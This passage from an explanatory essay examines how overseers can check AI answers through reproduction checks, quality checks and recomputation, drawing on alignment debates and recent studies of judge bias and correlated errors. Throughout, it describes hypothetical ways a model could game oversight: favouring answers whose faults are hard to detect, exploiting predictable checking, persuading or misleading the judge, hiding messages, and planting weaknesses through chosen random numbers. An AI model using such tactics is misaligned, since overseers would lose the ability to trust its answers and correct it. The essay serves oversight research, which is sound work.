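
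The overseer has to know the chance of detection to set the penalty. If the true chance is 0.5% instead of 1%, then with a penalty of 99, M still gains 0.5 on average from each bad answer. Saunders suggests using a low estimate of the chance, which makes the penalty larger than necessary but still discourages answers that M knows are bad.

Large penalties can also discourage good answers. Even when an essay on Shakespeare would be more useful, a model may write about an obscure blog post instead, because the Shakespeare essay might resemble a book it hasn't read. Mistakes by the checker have a similar effect. Suppose the overseer checks 1% of answers, the penalty is 99, and the check wrongly rejects 5% of good answers. A good answer that should earn 1 then earns 0.95 on average. If the check compares essays word for word and rejects 99% of the good ones, the average falls to 0.01, so M gains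 almost nothing by being honest.

Saunders also points out that M has an incentive to give answers whose faults, if any, are especially hard to find. Choosing which answers to check in a predictable way makes this worse, because if M can predict that the overseer never checks some kind of answer, no penalty will discourage bad answers of that kind. So an overseer who picks the most informative cases for training should still check some of the others at random.

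The proposal also assumes that M understands the penalty, but in reinforcement learning M has to learn about it from experience. If each bad answer has a 1% chance of being detected, M has a 37% chance of giving 100 in a row without being caught. When the overseer catches one, a single reward of −99 among many rewards of 1 can have a large and erratic effect on training.

GRPO removes that problem but also removes the extra deterrence. Suppose one of 16 candidates gets the penalty and the other 15 earn 1 each. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so the penalised candidate scores −3.87 and each of the others +0.26. The scores would be the same if the penalty were 1 instead of 99, because a larger penalty also increases the standard deviation. For the penalty's size to matter, the trainers would have to stop dividing by the standard deviation or apply the penalty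 after that step.

An overseer that checks more often can use a smaller penalty. With a 10% chance of detection, a penalty above 9 is enough, but the checks then take ten times as much work. Christiano suggests including rare, high-stakes decisions in training more often than they really occur and scaling down their rewards to match. An overseer could do this for the questions where a bad answer would do the most harm, and check other answers less often.

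## Is "would you give this answer?" the right question to ask?

A model trained on an overseer's verdicts learns to give answers that pass, so what it learns depends on what the overseer asks. The replies to "Would you have given this answer?" and "How good is this answer?" can differ, and neither establishes whether the answer is correct.

### Reproducible, correct and approved answers

Suppose someone multiplies two 300-digit primes and asks for the factors of the product. Finding them is practically impossible, but checking them takes a split second, and internet security depends on this difference. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives a similar example with 1,000-digit primes.

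If M somehow gives the two factors, the amplified system can multiply them and quickly test whether each is prime. An accurate system would then report that the factors are correct but that it would not have found them. The reproduction check therefore rejects a correct answer that the quality check accepts.

If the amplified assistant had tried the question itself, it would have answered something like "I can't factor this number", so M passes the reproduction check by giving that answer. A model trained on these checks would therefore earn a reward for giving up but not for factoring the number.

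The reproduction check can also accept a wrong answer and reject a correct one. Suppose an amplified system uses the earlier test based on Fermat's theorem, but wrongly takes a remainder of 1 as proof that a number is prime. It will output that 341 is prime, because 2³⁴⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 341, although 341 is 11 times 31. If M answers "341 is prime", the reproduction check accepts it, and the check has worked properly, because the system would have given that answer. If M answers "11 times 31", the reproduction check rejects it, while a quality check that multiplies the two numbers accepts it.

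An overseer can approve of a wrong answer too. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the flaw.

| Answer | Would the system give it? | Is it correct? | Does the overseer approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The factors of the 600-digit number | No | Yes | Yes |
| "341 is prime", judged by the faulty test | Yes | No | Yes |
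| A new and persuasive proof with a hidden flaw | No | No | Yes |
| A correct proof that the overseer can't follow | No | Yes | No |

Whether the system would have found an answer also depends on how it searches and when it stops. Suppose it tries the first 1,000 primes and then stops. The 1,000th prime is 7,919, so the system would find a factor of 7,919 but miss one of 7,927, the next prime. When M supplies the factors, the system only has to look at the smaller one to tell whether it would have found them itself. A person looking for a proof doesn't search in a fixed order like this, and reading someone else's proof may not tell them whether they would have thought of it.

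### The case for asking about reproduction

The choice between the two questions matches an older disagreement about whether M should learn from Amp(M)'s answers, as in imitative amplification, or from its ratings, as in approval-based amplification. Hubinger argues that imitation is safer because people can work out what its target is.

If M imitated Amp(M) perfectly, asking M a question would be the same as asking a person who can consult M. Each consultation would in turn be the same as asking another person who can consult M, and so on. This produces an enormous tree of people answering one another's questions, which Christiano named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". The trainers choose these people and their instructions, so they have some reason to trust what the tree does.

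With perfect approval-based training, M instead gives whatever answer gets the most approval from a person who consults an earlier model. That model was trained to get the most approval from a person consulting a still earlier one. Any model, at any level of this tree, may have learned to win approval with answers that only look good.

Hubinger's standard is that every model with a perfect score on the training objective should at least be trying to do what people want. No real model will get a perfect score, but he expects an objective that meets this standard to hold up better as training becomes more powerful. One reader objected that no objective based only on a model's answers can meet the standard, because a model could give perfect answers and also break into the computer it runs on. Another pointed out that human society consists of people too, yet often does things no sensible person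 would choose.

Wei Dai also pointed out that the trainers could make the tree safe by telling everyone in it to answer only simple arithmetic questions, so calling the tree safe means little unless it is also useful. Hubinger accepted this and revised his claim to be that a tree of carefully instructed people is more likely to be too weak than unsafe.

This argument applies only partly to the reproduction check. M's reward depends on what the system reports after reading M's answer, so M could still learn to influence the report. Hubinger doubts that having people write down their own answers first and then rate how close M came would solve this, since seeing M's answer could change how they rate it. But M has less room to cheat than under a quality check. A brilliant-sounding new argument might convince the system that M's answer is good, but the system could still truthfully say that it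 would never have thought of it.

Reproduction checks also teach M something slightly different from imitation. Suppose the system recommends the train in 60% of runs and a flight in 40%, and says yes at those same rates when asked whether it would give each answer. Imitation teaches M to recommend the train 60% of the time, but rewards from the checks teach it to recommend the train every time, because the train gets an average reward of 0.6 and the flight only 0.4.

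### The case for asking about quality

People may be much better at recognising good ideas than at having them. Hubinger notes that approval-based training could then produce ideas and arguments no human would have come up with, whereas imitation copies a person's methods along with their goals. In the factoring example, only the quality check would reward M for doing better than its overseer.

Hubinger also suggests that approval may be a richer training signal than an automatic measure of distance from the overseer's answer. A reader objected that a score contains much less information than a full answer, which is true in bits, as the earlier comparison of checks with recomputed answers showed. Hubinger replied that models often learn more from reinforcement learning than from copying. He allows that the distance measure could also give a rich signal if a powerful language model computed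 it.

Christiano had a more basic worry about imitation, which Dai summarised after an email discussion with him, Hubinger and Saunders. As amplification goes on, the overseer may become so capable that M can only approximate it, and an answer that is close to a good one may still be bad. In Christiano's example, a robot that almost copies an expert's movements may still fail to pick up a glass. Rewarding the result would help here, as it would with the tower of blocks.

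Christiano adds that imitating an answer one piece at a time can be harder than producing the whole answer. Suppose an expert picks two large primes, writes down their product and then writes down the primes. This is easy for the expert, who chose the primes first, but a model that learns to predict each digit from the digits before it has to factor the product to predict the primes.

Dai proposed that the overseer simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child. It could raise the difficulty until M stopped learning, then back off and try another approach. He reports that he got no reply.

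Ought, a research organisation that ran amplification experiments with human participants, had a practical reason for moving in the same direction as Christiano. Saunders told Dai that approval-based experiments were easier to run with people, partly because of the size of the trees the tasks needed. Saunders also thought approval-based training could meet Hubinger's standard, but by Dai's account he had not yet given a full argument for this.

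Even so, Saunders leaned towards imitation wherever it would work. He thought imitation was more likely to be safe when H can solve a problem by splitting it up, without searching through possible answers for the one rated highest. But he worried that many problems might need such a search. The person M imitates could also run one, which would give imitation the same weakness as approval. Telling people not to search this way might prevent that, but it might also leave the system unable to do difficult work.

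In the discussion under William_S's post, Dai describes how that weakness could show up in training. If Amp(M) gives some bad answer a high rating, a long enough training run will probably sample it eventually. The reward then makes M more likely to give it again, until M gives it most of the time. William_S agreed, and mentioned two possible remedies that nobody had yet shown to work. The overseer could put more computation into judging each new sample, or reject many answers that are probably good to avoid accepting a bad one. A reproduction check does the second, since it rejects every answer the system wouldn't have given, however good it looks.

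### Is evaluating an answer easier than producing one?

The case for quality checks assumes that judging an answer takes less skill or effort than producing it. For computations with exact answers, this is sometimes true and sometimes provably false. Researchers disagree about whether it holds for less well-defined work, especially research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. If judging that research is easier than doing it, people could hand much of it over to AI.

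Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, defended the assumption in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He points out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and that shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. He adds that companies spend far less time assessing employees than the employees spend working, and that promotions and firings would be close to random if those assessments didn't reflect performance at all.

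Leike's most detailed example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. When two committees reviewed the same papers separately, they agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they would have agreed 62.5% of the time if each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random. Two committees can also agree because they share blind spots, just as an amplified system can reproduce M's error. Leike claims only that the example shows something about writing papers that get into NeurIPS.

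He also lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. Nutritional supplements are often of poor quality because buyers would need a laboratory to test them. An answer designed to deceive may be much harder to judge than an honest one. If a program might contain an attack, the overseer can't safely run it, so writing a new program could be easier than finding the flaw. In that case, recomputing the answer would take less work than either kind of check.

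In the discussion of Leike's earlier post, *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued against the assumption. He relied on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or models try to score well on it. Choosing the research proposals that look best to a reviewer also favours the ones that fool the reviewer. Wentworth argued that only a small fraction of the ten-page documents that look like good proposals are good.

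Another commenter illustrated this with numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work, a random promising proposal has about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of working. Closer study would reduce the number that look promising, but the commenter guessed that 2¹⁵⁰ bad proposals might still look promising to an expert after five years of study.

Christiano replied that the same counting argument would show that almost everything a human researcher writes is persuasive but wrong. Its conclusion also hardly depends on the evaluator's skill, which he took as a sign that the argument had missed what matters. Neither people nor models pick proposals at random from everything that looks good. He conceded that when the review is short, fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work. He expects good work to become the easier way to pass when the review is long and the critics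 are well informed, though he says this depends on the kind of work.

Wentworth answered that human researchers can see how they arrived at their own proposal, so, unlike reviewers of AI work, they can trust the process as well as the result. Another participant made the related point that a model which imitates existing alignment research has no incentive to fool a reviewer. Both remarks are reasons to ask whether the assistant would give the same answer rather than whether the answer is good.

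Leike distinguished a strong claim, that people can reliably avoid accepting bad proposals, from a weak one, that people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. He thought the strong claim was probably false. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he gives the example of a model that points out possible bugs in a large program. A person can confirm a bug much more easily than find it.

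Dai doubted that help of this kind would be enough, because people are easily convinced by informal arguments and don't know when they can safely stop looking for flaws. His example was AES, a widely used encryption method. He guessed that designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort that people had put into learning what a good encryption method looks like, and still nobody has proved that it is secure. Christiano still thought that recognising a good method was clearly easier than inventing one. They disagree partly about how to count the effort of learning to judge encryption methods, which is enormous for the first method but useful again for every later one.

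In another exchange, Wentworth used computer programs to show that producing an answer can be easier than checking it. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. A reader gave a simpler example. Multiplying two primes is easy, but confirming that a 600-digit number is the product of exactly two primes generally means factoring it. Christiano responded that an overseer can send back anything that is hard to check and ask for a clearer version. M could then supply the two primes, which would make the answer easy to check. This works as long as good answers have clear versions and M has the resources to try again.

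Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He says that when he looks closely at things he has bought, most turn out to be bad in ways he hadn't noticed. A desk can put a screen at an angle that makes his neck sore hours later, and he may not connect the two. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix these flaws. He expects people who delegate research to AI to have the same trouble noticing flaws.

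Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, replied that he can easily tell whether he can sit comfortably in a chair, though he couldn't make one. Rohin Shah objected that Wentworth had argued against a different claim. Showing that evaluation is hard doesn't show that it is harder than production. A badly designed keyboard would count against Christiano's view only if building a better one took less work than noticing its faults.

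Wentworth then narrowed his position. He thinks people can't safely delegate the work if their survival depends on an AI system having a property they can't check, however easy everything else is to check. His examples include whether the system is strategically deceiving them. Xu agreed that some important properties are hard to verify, and said that the chance of catching every dangerous flaw with current understanding is low. But he thought people could detect some kinds of deception, and that what they learned could help them find others or know when to stop. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, expects the difficulty of checking to vary within the field, because people have a better record of judging experimental science than philosophy or predictions about the future.

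A reproduction check avoids Wentworth's problem only if the two answers match even in the properties people can't see. If they do, people who trust the process inside Amp(M) could trust an answer it would have given without having to list every property that matters. Leike mentions that someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden weakness in a model. If M wrote training code with this flaw, the amplified system might look at the code and truthfully say that it would have written the same program. But it would have chosen different random numbers, and that difference would look harmless to an overseer who doesn't know about this attack.

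## Can seeing the answer mislead the checker?

The check misses the planted weakness because the amplified system is judging a choice that someone else made. An overseer who recomputes the answer can discard M's version and use the second one, whose random numbers the attacker did not choose. M still has some influence over the second answer because copies of M handle the subquestions.

In recomputation, M's answer is used only in the final comparison. If a program compares two numbers, M can't use persuasion to get a match. Comparing two essays takes judgement, so a cleverly written essay might still convince the judge that it makes the same points as the other one. In a reproduction check, H reads M's answer before deciding which subquestions to ask, and may pass parts of it on to the copies of M. The answer can draw H's attention to the parts that withstand checking. It might also contain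 text that influences the judge, whether or not anyone intended that.

### Knowing what the model knows

In 2016 Paul Christiano described the problem of informed oversight: how to make sure an overseer knows everything a model knows about how good the model's answer is. In the simplest setup, the model takes one action and the overseer rewards it. If the overseer is smarter than the model, its judgement ought to be good enough, because it should be able to spot any trick the model could think of.

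The overseer's judgement doesn't have to be perfect. Arbital's *Informed oversight* says that rewards work if they are an efficient estimate of an answer's true value from M's point of view, which roughly means that M can't predict the overseer's mistakes. Suppose the overseer's scores are often 10 points too high or too low, but M can't predict which. M then scores highest on average by giving its best answer. If M learns that one kind of answer always gets 10 points too many, it scores higher by giving that kind.

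Christiano's example is a model that is meant to produce original art. A painting may look wonderful and still be a copy, and the overseer can't tell without knowing what the model copied. If the model keeps its source pictures in a separate memory, the overseer can look up which ones it used. If training has stored a picture in the model's weights, there may be no record of its use.

Like the library in Saunders's plagiarism example, the paintings can be treated as an oracle, a source of facts that anyone can look up one at a time. An overseer who looks at 1,000 out of a million paintings at random has a 0.1% chance of seeing the original, even if M looked at just ten. If the overseer knew which ten M had looked at, looking at those ten would be enough.

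A reproduction check can go wrong on two more examples from Arbital. In one, M fills in part of a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions. The overseer can solve the puzzle, but its solution probably won't match M's entries, so it can't tell whether they belong to a different valid solution. M can settle this by showing the completed grid. In the other, M draws a cat, and the picture might contain a hidden message. The amplified system could truthfully say it would have drawn a similar cat. A comment under the Arbital page points out that M can prove a message is there by revealing how to read it, but there is no short proof that a picture contains no message.

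Wei Dai suggested a question very close to the reproduction check, in which the overseer imagines that it had come up with the action and asks how strongly it would then approve. It would sometimes approve of actions with bad consequences it hadn't foreseen, but the same would happen if it made the decisions itself. Christiano replied that the cases differ, because an overseer that works out a sophisticated plan understands why it works, unless it found the plan by luck or by a very powerful search. An overseer that reads a finished plan can approve of it without having had any of the thoughts that produced it.

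Dai also asked why the overseer couldn't just give low scores to actions it doesn't understand. Christiano said that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that a model that has to avoid them will lose out to models that don't. By the time amplification lets the overseer understand one such action, M may be capable of others that are even harder to understand. This can happen because training adjusts M's weights over a huge amount of data. The overseer can study the same data, but its explicit reasoning may not recover every pattern M has learned.

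### Searching for an answer that passes

M can exploit the overseer's weaknesses without understanding them. Suppose a check accepts 1% of wrong answers, and M tries 1,000 wrong answers to a question, each judged independently. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%, and on average ten will. To keep that chance below 1% across all 1,000 answers, the check could accept no more than about one wrong answer in 100,000.

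Most of the answers that pass can be wrong even when the check looks accurate. For example, one in 1,000 of M's attempts might be right, and the check might accept every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones would then pass, so only about 9% of the accepted answers would be right.

Recomputation is much less vulnerable to this kind of search. Suppose the amplified system solves each question once, without seeing any of M's attempts, and gets 1% of questions wrong. On the other 99%, no wrong answer can match the system's, however many M tries. A search therefore has at most a 1% chance of succeeding on a given question, although M can still learn mistakes the system makes regularly.

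Dai made a similar argument against training M on the overseer's evaluations. He was discussing Hubinger's plan, in which an overseer looks inside a model during training for signs that it is planning an attack. Dai pointed out that M might think about something unrelated that happens to trigger a flaw in the evaluation. Training would then strengthen that line of thought because it earned a high reward, and the overseer would find no hostile plan to object to.

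Hubinger agreed the concern was real. He suggested having the amplified system inspect the whole series of models produced during training and retrain from the point just before a problem appeared. The system wouldn't have to recognise every attack, because it could also send back any model it was unsure about for training to make that model more transparent. He expected training to change models slowly enough for this to work. Dai answered that training may use far more computation than the model being trained, so it could find attacks the model would never find. He added that future training methods may be less gradual.

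Dai was much more optimistic about a system that learned its answers from supervised labels and used rewards only to make the model transparent. A label is fixed before M answers, so M can't change it by writing something persuasive. As Dai understood it, Christiano and Ought planned to use rewards for the answers as well, which would expose the evaluation of every answer to many kinds of flaw. Hubinger mostly agreed and said he was more sceptical than Christiano about giving up supervised labels.

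Christiano accepted the risk because he thought the overseer's vulnerabilities would need fixing either way. Searching through many actions for the one with the highest rating is a useful way to solve problems, and an AI system that can't do it will struggle to compete. Amplification also includes whatever searching the people inside it do. He hoped to deal with the vulnerabilities mostly through security amplification, which combines many copies of an overseer into a system that is harder to fool than any one of them. Dai thought a search run by the overseer would still be safer than one run by training, because the overseer knows the situation and can decide how many candidates are safe to test. He also worried that the rules for splitting up a task could contain mistakes, like bugs in a program.

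Christiano mentioned one partial protection: keeping M close to a model trained by imitation. Suppose one in a million of the imitating model's answers fools the overseer. If M picks at random from the top-rated 1% of that model's answers, at most one in 10,000 of M's picks will fool the overseer on average, even if all the misleading answers get the highest ratings. But M will also rarely give an excellent answer that the imitating model almost never produces.

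### Judges who have seen the answer

People tend to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. Confirmation bias is the more general habit of favouring whatever supports an existing belief. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether people could check a model's answers by doing their own research. They recruited 106 freelancers and gave them 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translating Lojban, an invented language.

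Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read a long answer by GPT-4, researched the question online and estimated again. Half also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after the research, even when those answers were wrong. The guidance made no overall difference, but the study was designed to detect an improvement of about four questions in 48 and could have missed a smaller one.

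Everyone in the experiment saw the model's answer, so the experiment doesn't show how the same people would have done researching the questions without it. Some may have found misleading web pages that would have fooled them anyway. But the experiment does show that time and outside sources aren't enough to make judges doubt a wrong answer.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people could question an older model, GPT-3.5, before answering. They were right 69% of the time and would have done better by always accepting the model's answers, which were right 75% of the time. People who also read the model's arguments for both possible answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

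But accepting every answer is useless as a check. If M is right 95% of the time, a judge who always says yes will also be right 95% of the time, while letting through every wrong answer. Many earlier experiments avoided this problem by having the model argue for the wrong answer half the time. Recchia and colleagues point out that those experiments couldn't test what happens when judges know the model is usually right, as a real overseer likely would.

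A judge can rationally be swayed by M's answer. If M is right 95% of the time, the odds that its answer is correct are 19 to 1. Suppose the judge then finds evidence that is ten times as likely to turn up if the answer is wrong. The odds fall to 1.9 to 1, so the judge should still say the answer is probably right. But that verdict rests mostly on M's track record, and an overseer who treats it as new evidence counts the track record twice. Recomputation avoids this because the system reports what it found before learning what M said.

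*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that model judges agree well with people's preferences overall, but also favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them. The last bias is a particular concern when M is part of the system that judges M's answers. The paper argues that when a model is trying to get past a checker, the checker needs a limit on how often it accepts a false claim, whatever strategy the model uses, as well as good average accuracy.

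Reading a full solution doesn't always help a model judge correctness either. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) tested models on olympiad problems, which are difficult questions from school mathematics competitions. DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 were about as likely to call a solution "correct" as "wrong", whether or not it was correct. When models had to pick the correct solution from a pair, o1, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 did no better than guessing. Newer models are much better at mathematics, so we can't infer much from these results about how well they would do. But the tested models had these difficulties even with complete solutions to read, when checking might be expected to be easier than solving.

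Better models don't necessarily write answers that are easier to check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measured how much a model's explanation of its answer helped raters tell whether the answer was right. Across seven models and five benchmarks, larger models and further training gave much more accurate answers, but the explanations were no more helpful and sometimes less so, especially when the answer was wrong. Adding relevant information from outside the model made the explanations more helpful, but rewriting them in a different style or adding words that expressed the right level of confidence didn't. Most of the raters were language models, though a smaller study with people supported the results.

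### Mistakes that models share

An overseer could use a different model as the checker, hoping it would make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. This happened more often when the models came from the same developer or shared a base architecture, and when both were accurate. So as models improve, finding one that makes different mistakes may get harder.

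Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the same problem in model judges. Among ten judges, the average correlation between the errors of any two was 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. They estimate that the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for averaging *n* measurements with correlation ρ gives the same result:

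*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5.

Adding more judges of the same kind would help very little, because the result stays below 1/ρ, which is 4.8, however large *n* becomes. The correlation was even stronger among the most accurate frontier judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons between two AI systems, one system seemed significantly better only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

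Shared errors weaken recomputation as well. Suppose M and the amplified system each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, only 1.2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. This rises to 3.4% with a correlation of 0.21 and to 8.5% with a correlation of 0.8, which is hardly better than M's unchecked error rate of 10%. The correlation could well be closer to 0.8 when the amplified system is made of copies of M, because a false belief that M holds can affect both its original answer and its replies to subquestions. A reproduction check has this weakness too, along with the risk that M's answer will mislead the system.

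Using a different kind of judge may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", which are cheaper and faster, on grading work against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident mistakes, even when they used more effort. A second decision model, from another company, also agreed with the language models more than their accuracy would explain, and passing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains. Some of these apparent mistakes may reflect the human graders' unwritten conventions or disagreements among the graders. The study couldn't separate these explanations from shared training.

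### Ways to protect the check

The most direct protection is to have the amplified system answer before it sees M's answer, and have a separate judge compare the two. This is recomputation, so it gives up the saving that made the reproduction check attractive. With the earlier figures of 1,000 units to recompute an answer and 100 to check one, each check takes ten times as many units.

The system can also commit to part of an answer before reading M's. For the number of primes below 8,051, it could write down its rough estimate of 895. That takes almost no work and makes an answer of 5,000 hard to accept, but it doesn't help to distinguish 1,010 from 1,011. H can also hide M's answer from the copies that handle the subquestions, as in the one-level check of the prime count. Then only H can be misled, although H's choice of subquestions may still depend on what M wrote.

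Another option is to limit how much of the answer anyone reads at once, which researchers call low-bandwidth oversight. A 20-bit message has about a million possible values, so testers could try every one to see which mislead the reader, which would be impossible for a full page. But the system has to judge a long answer in many tiny pieces, which takes much more work and makes it easy to miss how the pieces fit together. Hubinger doubted that such a system could compete with less restricted ones, while Dai recalled that Christiano had been evenly divided on the question.

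Using a second model means running another check, and how much that helps depends on how many mistakes the two models share. Suppose each accepts 1% of wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 0.01%. If the second repeats half of the first one's false acceptances, both will accept 0.5%, so the second check only halves the errors. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the judges' accuracy and shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples, where the right answers are known. Such examples can be expensive, though, and may not exist for questions that are too hard for people.

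An overseer can also keep using the reproduction check but recompute a random sample of the answers it accepts. The arithmetic is the same as for sampling a provider's records, so if 300 answers all match, the overseer can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the accepted answers would fail recomputation. This works best for questions with one right answer. By the figures above, 300 recomputations take as much work as 3,000 reproduction checks, which adds only 3% to the work of checking 100,000 answers. How often to recompute answers during training depends on the penalties for failing, as in Saunders's proposal.

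The sample won't reveal mistakes that M and the amplified system share, so the overseer still needs some trusted examples. The result also applies only to the version of M that wrote the sampled answers. If training continues to reward answers that pass the reproduction check, M may later learn to fool it, and the overseer will need a new sample to find out.

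## Do language models know what they would have answered?

A reproduction check can fail even when M's answer contains nothing misleading and the amplified system replies honestly. The system has to know what it would have answered without working the answer out again, and it may not know this.

Researchers have tested similar abilities in single language models. Some models predict simple features of their own answers better than other models can, but this advantage hasn't appeared in every test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes the evidence as mixed.

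### Agreement between answering and judging

In September 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens by having a model answer a question and then judge its own answer. A model that approved everything would look perfectly consistent, so they sometimes asked for a deliberately wrong answer, or made the model choose between two options in random order. With these changes, guessing scores 50%.

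GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time on average, and GPT-3.5 79.1%, over five tasks that included arithmetic, general knowledge and rewriting text in another style. Alpaca-30B, an open model, averaged 59.9% over six tasks. Consistency varied widely between tasks. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on general knowledge, but only 52% when it had to write in keeping with a persona despite a conflicting instruction.

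These models are now old, but the experiment shows the risk of asking "Is this right?" to find out whether a system would have given a particular answer. GPT-4's verdicts conflicted with its own answers about a quarter of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca only on the cases in which its answer and its verdict agreed. After three rounds, its average consistency had risen from 65.1% to 94.1%. The starting figure was higher than before because Alpaca now reasoned step by step on the arithmetic tasks. On general knowledge, Alpaca became much more consistent, rising from 79.9% to 96.4%, but its share of correct answers rose only from 66.3% to 67.5%.

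A check also has to work on answers that the model would rarely give. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared two scores across a range of candidate answers. One was based on how likely the model was to begin its own reply with the candidate's first token, and the other on how strongly it favored "yes" when asked whether the candidate was correct. The small model Gemma-2-2B answered "yes" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but ranked "mammal" low as a completion of "A poodle is a kind of". For olives, "fruit" was its most likely completion, but it answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit.

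On questions about categories like these, the correlation between Gemma's two scores was 0.76, partly because both scores were higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. Among the correct answers alone, the correlation was 0.55, and on a set of trivia questions it was only 0.19.

The *RankAlign* training method makes a model say "yes" more readily to answers it is more likely to write. This is almost what an overseer would want from a reproduction check, but the model is still asked whether the answer is correct, not whether it would give that answer. The correlation between saying "yes" to an answer and being likely to write it rose by 0.32 on average across the three small models tested, and reached 0.57 for Gemma on trivia. But the training also changed what Gemma would write. The share of correct trivia answers whose first token was among its 100 most likely fell from 88.6% to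 44.5%. An overseer who trained an amplified system this way might get accurate reports about a system that had become worse at answering. This damage isn't inevitable, since the two Llama models in the study kept most of their accuracy on trivia.

### Why the two scores should differ

Even a perfectly consistent model shouldn't give the same score to "I would give this answer" and "this answer is right". If a model is asked to name a noble gas, a good judge would accept any of the seven, but the model will answer "helium" far more often than "oganesson".

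Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, work out how the two scores should be related. Let *v* be the model's confidence that an answer is correct. If the answer is correct, the model gives it with some average probability *s* when asked for a correct answer. If it is incorrect, the model gives it with some average probability *s*′ when asked for an incorrect one. The chances of getting the answer from each request are then

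*g* = *v* × *s* and *g*′ = (1 − *v*) × *s*′.

Dividing one by the other gives

*g*/*g*′ = *v*/(1 − *v*) × *s*/*s*′.

If the model produces a familiar word more often than an unfamiliar one by the same factor in both cases, *s* and *s*′ are equal and cancel out, leaving the odds that the answer is correct.

Suppose a model is 90% sure that oganesson is a noble gas, and that *s* and *s*′ are both 1%. It says "oganesson" 0.9% of the time when asked for a noble gas and 0.1% of the time when asked for something that isn't one. The ratio of these two rates is 9, which matches the model's 90-to-10 odds that oganesson is a noble gas. So the model is 90% sure the answer is right but would give it less than once in 100 tries. A check of whether the model would reproduce the answer should use the 0.9% rather than the 90%, which is the figure for a quality check.

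The correction removed much of the apparent inconsistency in real models. Gemma-2-9b was tested on writing tasks with strict instructions, such as including ten placeholders in an email. It gave a correct response a higher raw likelihood than an incorrect one only 57.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. Subtracting a measure of how common each text was in general raised this to 81%. Training the model to make the corrected likelihoods agree with its verdicts raised it to 85.1%, and raised the correlation between the two from 0.36 to 0.63.

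The researchers assumed that *s* and *s*′ are equal but couldn't test this directly. They also judged fixed sets of responses and didn't show that the model's own first answers improved. For an overseer running a reproduction check, the correction is counterproductive because it removes the effect of how common an answer is, which partly determines whether the system would give it.

The gap between recognising an answer and producing one may grow as models improve. *UQ* (2025) had models judge another model's answers to hard questions and found that their ability to judge improved faster than their ability to answer, though the trend was noisy. If that continues, reproduction checks will reject more answers that the system can recognise as right. But judging was still far from reliable. When one model answered unsolved questions, the automatic judge passed 12% of its answers and human reviewers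 passed 4%.

### Predicting an answer without giving it

If an experimenter tests whether a model can predict its own answer by asking "What would you say if someone asked you for the capital of France?", the model can ignore the first half of the sentence and name the capital. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, avoided this by asking about a feature of the answer, such as its second character or whether the number it would give is even. The model had to respond without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers then compared its prediction with the answer it gave in a separate conversation.

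At first, the models predicted their own responses about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common response. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on sets of questions it hadn't seen. To check whether the model had information about itself beyond what was in the examples, they trained a second model on the same examples.

| Model to predict | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy when another model predicts it |
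|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o was the stronger model overall, but it predicted Llama less well than Llama predicted itself. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35%. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was less than one percentage point.

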